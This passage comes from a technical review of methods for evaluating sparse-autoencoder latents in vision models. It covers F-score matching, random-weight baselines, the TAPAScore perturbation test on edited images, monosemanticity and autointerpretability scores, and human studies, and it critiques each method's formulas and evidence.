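3. Score all the latents against the remaining images, and add the best one to the group. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active, which is a logical OR.
4. Stop when the group has three latents or when another one would not raise its F1 score.

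For picking latents, the researchers recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\, P R}{0.25\, P + R}.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 bird photographs show a striped belly, and three latents respond to stripes of some kind.

| Latent | Active images | With striped belly | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ | $F_{0.5}$ after the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine streaks on the belly | 8 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.77 | – |
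| Bold bars | 12 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Stripes anywhere | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Using $F_{0.5}$, the method first picks "fine streaks", which leaves 12 photographs to cover. "Bold bars" covers 10 of those and wrongly adds 2 others. The two latents are then active on 20 photographs, 18 of them correct, so the group's F1 is 0.90. Adding "stripes anywhere" would lower it to 0.67, so the method stops. If it had chosen by F1, it would have started with "stripes anywhere" and stayed at 0.67, because combining latents with OR can add photographs but not remove them.

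That limitation affects the paper's own motivating example, in which "striped belly" splits into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. An image should then count only if both latents are active (a logical AND). If the belly latent is active on 60 photographs, including all 20 with striped bellies, and overlaps with "stripes anywhere" only on those 20, an AND would match the concept perfectly. An OR is active on 80 photographs and has an F1 of 0.40. (The paper prints an AND in its formula for the overall score, but its algorithm and its second score both use OR.) The method therefore corrects for absorption and for splits into subtypes, but not for concepts that the dictionary composes from a property and a place. For such concepts, a low score may understate what the latents encode.

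Turning activations into ones and zeros also discards their strength. La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron can respond to different things at different strengths, and Klotz and colleagues want their score to penalise latents that do this. A matching method that used the full activations did worse than theirs on CUB but was competitive on COCO for small and medium dictionaries.

### Correcting for the size of the dictionary

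With 4,096 latents, some will match a concept by chance. Even a useless latent that is active on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.18 for an attribute in 10% of images.

Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same matching on an autoencoder with random weights and subtract its average score from the trained autoencoder's score. For example, if a trained autoencoder scores 0.30 with 256 latents and 0.35 with 4,096, while untrained ones score 0.10 and 0.20, the adjusted score falls from 0.20 to 0.15 even though the raw score rises. In their experiments, the untrained scores increased steadily with the number of latents.

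### Changing one thing in the image

A latent can match a concept merely because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. The four images that most activated one latent matched to "sports ball" all had to do with tennis, but not all of them showed a ball. Changing either the ball or the tennis court while keeping the other the same would separate their effects on the latent.

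The researchers used an image generator, Flux2, to edit real photographs. In synCUB, each pair of images shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a breast pattern changed from solid to spotted. In synCOCO, the edit removes all objects of one kind and leaves the rest of the scene. The researchers did not add objects because some, such as a car in a dining room, would look unnatural.

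| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects changed | 43 | 79 |
| Manual check | Only pairs flagged by a classifier | Every pair kept |

The most common fault in synCOCO was an object that had not fully disappeared. In a blind check of 150 unflagged synCUB pairs, the researchers rejected 11%, so roughly one in ten of the unchecked pairs may be faulty.

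The perturbation score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond to these edits. Let $G$ be the group of latents matched to an attribute, and let $z_l$ and $\hat z_l$ be 1 if latent $l$ is active before and after the edit. The response to one edit is

$$\delta = \max_{l \in G} \hat z_l - \max_{l \in G} z_l,$$

which is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for the attributes that were added and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those that were removed, and

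$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. The "striped" group switches on after 40 edits and off after 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.35$. The "solid" group switches off after 30 and on after 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.20$. The score is 0.55 out of a possible 2. On synCOCO, which only has removals, the maximum is 1. Random changes cancel out, so a meaningless match scores about 0. But a group that was already active before the edit can't switch on, so the score misses any further rise in its activations.

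An edit might also disturb unrelated latents, so Klotz and colleagues measured how often the latent groups for unedited attributes switched on or off. The average was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call these rates low, but 21% is a lot of background noise for a test of selectivity. Some of that noise may come from imperfect edits.

### What the two scores found

The researchers first tested the scores by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching scores dropped clearly without training, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three older measures did not reliably separate the conditions. One measures whether neighbouring images in the original representation stay neighbours, and it was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

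For all four variants, groups of latents matched concepts better than single latents did, as expected if concepts split across latents. On CUB, however, linear probes still outperformed the groups, so CLIP's representations contain attribute information that a linear classifier can find but no small group of latents isolates. Chanin and colleagues also found that no autoencoder matched the linear probe in language models.

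Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to edits. For TopK autoencoders on CUB, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved for every variant until it levelled off, and TAPAScore eventually fell for three of the four. The fourth, Matryoshka, did best with 2,048 latents but had lower scores overall. The declines were milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

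One possible explanation is that latents in a large dictionary become too specific. A latent for "striped belly on a small brown bird" helps match the labels on real photographs, but it may stay inactive when an edit puts stripes on a crow. Overfitting probably contributes on CUB, which has fewer than three photographs per latent at the largest dictionary size. Two of the variants trained on CUB became worse at reconstructing new images as their dictionaries grew. Overfitting cannot explain the result on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, which fits their data, but the best size probably depends on the number and variety of training images.

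Klotz and colleagues point out that TAPAScore inherits the limits of the annotations because it uses groups chosen by label. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images lacked the label because the orange was on the bird's underside. The latents had apparently encoded the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one top image showed stripes that the annotators had missed. For the rare "purple underparts", none of the four images was correct. Here the problem seems to be the latents, which had few examples to learn from.

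### Scoring latents by how similar their images are

Pach and colleagues avoid annotations altogether. Their monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike to another network, usually DINOv2. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $\tilde a_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is an average weighted by activation:

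$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \tilde a_i \tilde a_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \ne j} \tilde a_i \tilde a_j}.$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on each of two koala photographs and 0.5 on a picture of a ruler. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler picture. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is $(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5$.

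The formula in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent active on 1% of images could never score above about 0.0001, so the scores near 0.9 that the researchers report for koala and hockey latents must come from a weighted average.

To check the score against human judgment, they asked 71 Mechanical Turk workers which of two image sets was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions with three answers each, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This is solid evidence that the score tracks how coherent a latent's top images look, but it doesn't show that people can name what the images share or that other images of the same thing activate the latent.

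The monosemanticity score was also one of the three measures that Klotz and colleagues found unreliable. Its average over all latents was about the same for trained, untrained and random activations. They acknowledge that its designers meant it for comparing individual latents, not whole dictionaries.

### Predicting activations from a description

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, adapts the autointerpretability score from language models to images. A language model both describes a latent and predicts its activations from the description:

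1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of image patches.
2. Cut each image into a grid of 4 by 4 cells, and let a captioning model describe every cell.
3. Take the ten images that activate a latent most. Show a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the latent responds to.
4. Give the model this description and the captions of ten other images, five from the top ten and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 cells, from 0 to 10.
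5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For one latent, the model's description was "green vegetation", with details about leaves and grass. The predicted activations were 9 in cells where the true value was 5, but the correlation was still 0.76 because the predictions were high and low in the right places. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score for one autoencoder from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the images show.

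A score may be low because the captions leave out the relevant detail, because the description is wrong, or because the prediction fails even though the description is right. The choice of images also affects the score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation on a mixture of top and random images hardly penalises descriptions that are too broad, although here the inactive cells within each top image provide some extra checks.

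### What 14 images can show

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with people on two latents, one for branches and one for water. For each latent, participants saw five images with activations marked as low, medium or high, wrote down what the latent responded to, and then marked the 16 cells of ten further images. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions. The correlation was undefined for six of the 20 images because the latent was inactive everywhere in them. On the other 14, the model's score for an image correlated with the participants' average score at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

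The interval excludes zero but is compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a very strong one. Narrowing it to about ±0.1 would take roughly 145 images. The larger problem is that the study compares images, while the score is meant to compare latents, and more images of branches and water would not solve this. Both the model and the participants scored higher on "water" than on "branches" (0.88 against 0.66 for the model, 0.63 against 0.51 for the participants), but two latents would fall in the same order half the time by chance. Both latents also had clear meanings. The study is therefore evidence that the procedure is workable, but it cannot show that people would find a latent with a score of 0.4 easier to understand than one with a score of 0.1.

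### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also trained three kinds of autoencoder on three networks and three datasets, and computed seven common measures for all 27 combinations. The autoencoders explained 89–99% of the variance in the representations, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction is no evidence that latents are easy to describe. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores were not clearly related.

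Some of this disagreement may come from the setup. The 27 combinations mostly contrast three designs, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent cases would. Two of the designs were hardly sparse, with about 50% and 20% of their 12,288 latents active at a time. The third, matching pursuit, had only 0.8% active and scored highest on autointerpretability in six of the nine comparisons.

The researchers also give the monosemanticity formula that divides by the number of pairs, and they report scores between 0.0004 and 0.11. If their code follows that formula, a latent scores lower simply because it is active on fewer images. A latent at full strength on half the images, with an average similarity of 0.8, would score 0.2, while an equally coherent one at full strength on 1% would score 0.00008. The comparison would then penalise the sparsest autoencoders, so the lack of correlation with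 this score is weak evidence. The broader warning that one measure cannot substitute for another is better supported, because Klotz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different data.

### Asking people whether a name fits

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked 32 volunteers about latents more directly. Their method trains one autoencoder on patches and another on whole images, and learns which patch latents make up each image latent. For example, an image latent for cars might be linked to patch latents for wheels and windscreens.

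In one survey, participants saw the name of an object and three images with a highlighted region, and judged whether the region was a valid part of the object. They accepted the ten links from the new method more often than ten based on how often latents were active together. In the other survey, they chose the best name for each of 15 latents from four options: the new method's label, CLIP-Dissect's label, a random label and "none of the above". The new method did better than CLIP-Dissect. It compares activations with text patch by patch, whereas CLIP-Dissect uses only the whole image and so may label a licence plate "car".

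Both surveys compare methods and provide little evidence about latents in general. The object latents came from the quarter that best matched ImageNet's classes, and the naming survey included only latents on which the two methods disagreed. Picking a label from a short list is also easier than thinking of one.

Naming a latent correctly is hard even when the latent is perfect. In a test without human participants, Benou and Riklin Raviv treated the outline of each of 40 labelled object parts as the activity of an ideal unit. With 51 names to choose from, their method named 18 of the 40 correctly, and CLIP-Dissect named 15. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that the latent itself is flawed.

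### Showing what a latent changes

Two latents can also be active on the same images, in the same places, and still encode different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing a latent and turning the result back into a picture. For a patch with representation $h$, they compute

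$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the latent's activation and $w_k$ its direction in the decoder. With $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes, with $\gamma = 0$ the latent's contribution disappears, and larger values amplify it. A separate network, trained to rebuild images from such representations, then draws the result. For one latent, the top images could have meant pale tails, a certain tail pose or birds in flight. Amplifying it made the tail feathers bright white.

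To test whether these pictures help, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and had it pick which of two similar photographs activated the latent more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the results for DINOv3.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
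| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions raised accuracy by one to two points on the three specialised datasets and slightly lowered it on ImageNet. Adding images with low activation, which are much easier to obtain, raised accuracy more, consistent with the gains that Bouanani and colleagues got from contrastive examples. Text descriptions gave the lowest accuracy on every dataset. A score of 62.8% is equivalent to answering about a quarter of the pairs reliably and guessing on the rest. The latents were more predictable from images than from words, so some may encode consistent properties that are hard to put into a sentence. However, no people took part, and the model may just write poor descriptions of birds and cars.

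The reconstructions are also imperfect evidence. Gu and colleagues found that interventions moved a patch latent in the intended direction only 64% of the time, so a striking change in the picture may be partly due to other latents.

### Whether latents do better than neurons

The most favourable evidence comes from comparisons with the network's own neurons. In five layers of CLIP, Pach and colleagues found that the best neuron had a monosemanticity score of only 0.01. The best latent of a BatchTopK autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. The autoencoder had as many latents as the layer had neurons, so the latents did not have more chances to score well by luck. With 64 times as many latents, the best score reached 1.00 in every layer. That figure is less impressive, since a latent active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score 1.

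Latents can also affect a model's behaviour. Pach and colleagues set one latent in CLIP to a chosen value while LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, answered questions about an image. They could make LLaVA mention the latent's concept or leave it out. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers selected the latents.

Chiaburu and colleagues found a smaller advantage. In the final layer of a DINO network, latents had an average autointerpretability score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for neurons. In earlier layers, most neurons had no valid score, so the comparison means little there. Klotz and colleagues compared latents with untrained autoencoders and linear probes but not with neurons, so their annotation-based scores don't show whether latents do better than neurons.

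Most criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns their reliability. A latent with convincing top images may miss part of its concept through absorption, and a name based on those images may not fit other images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that latents' names agreed better with ordinary test images than with images unlike the training data. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A latent for striped bellies in one training run may therefore have no counterpart in another.

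Averages over a whole dictionary can still be stable across training runs. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained their autoencoders three times and measured how well the patch latents lined up with outlined object parts. The score was 49.1, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs. It is therefore safer to use one or a few runs to judge how well a dictionary covers a set of concepts than to show that the network has a particular feature, which requires finding a matching latent in several independently trained dictionaries.
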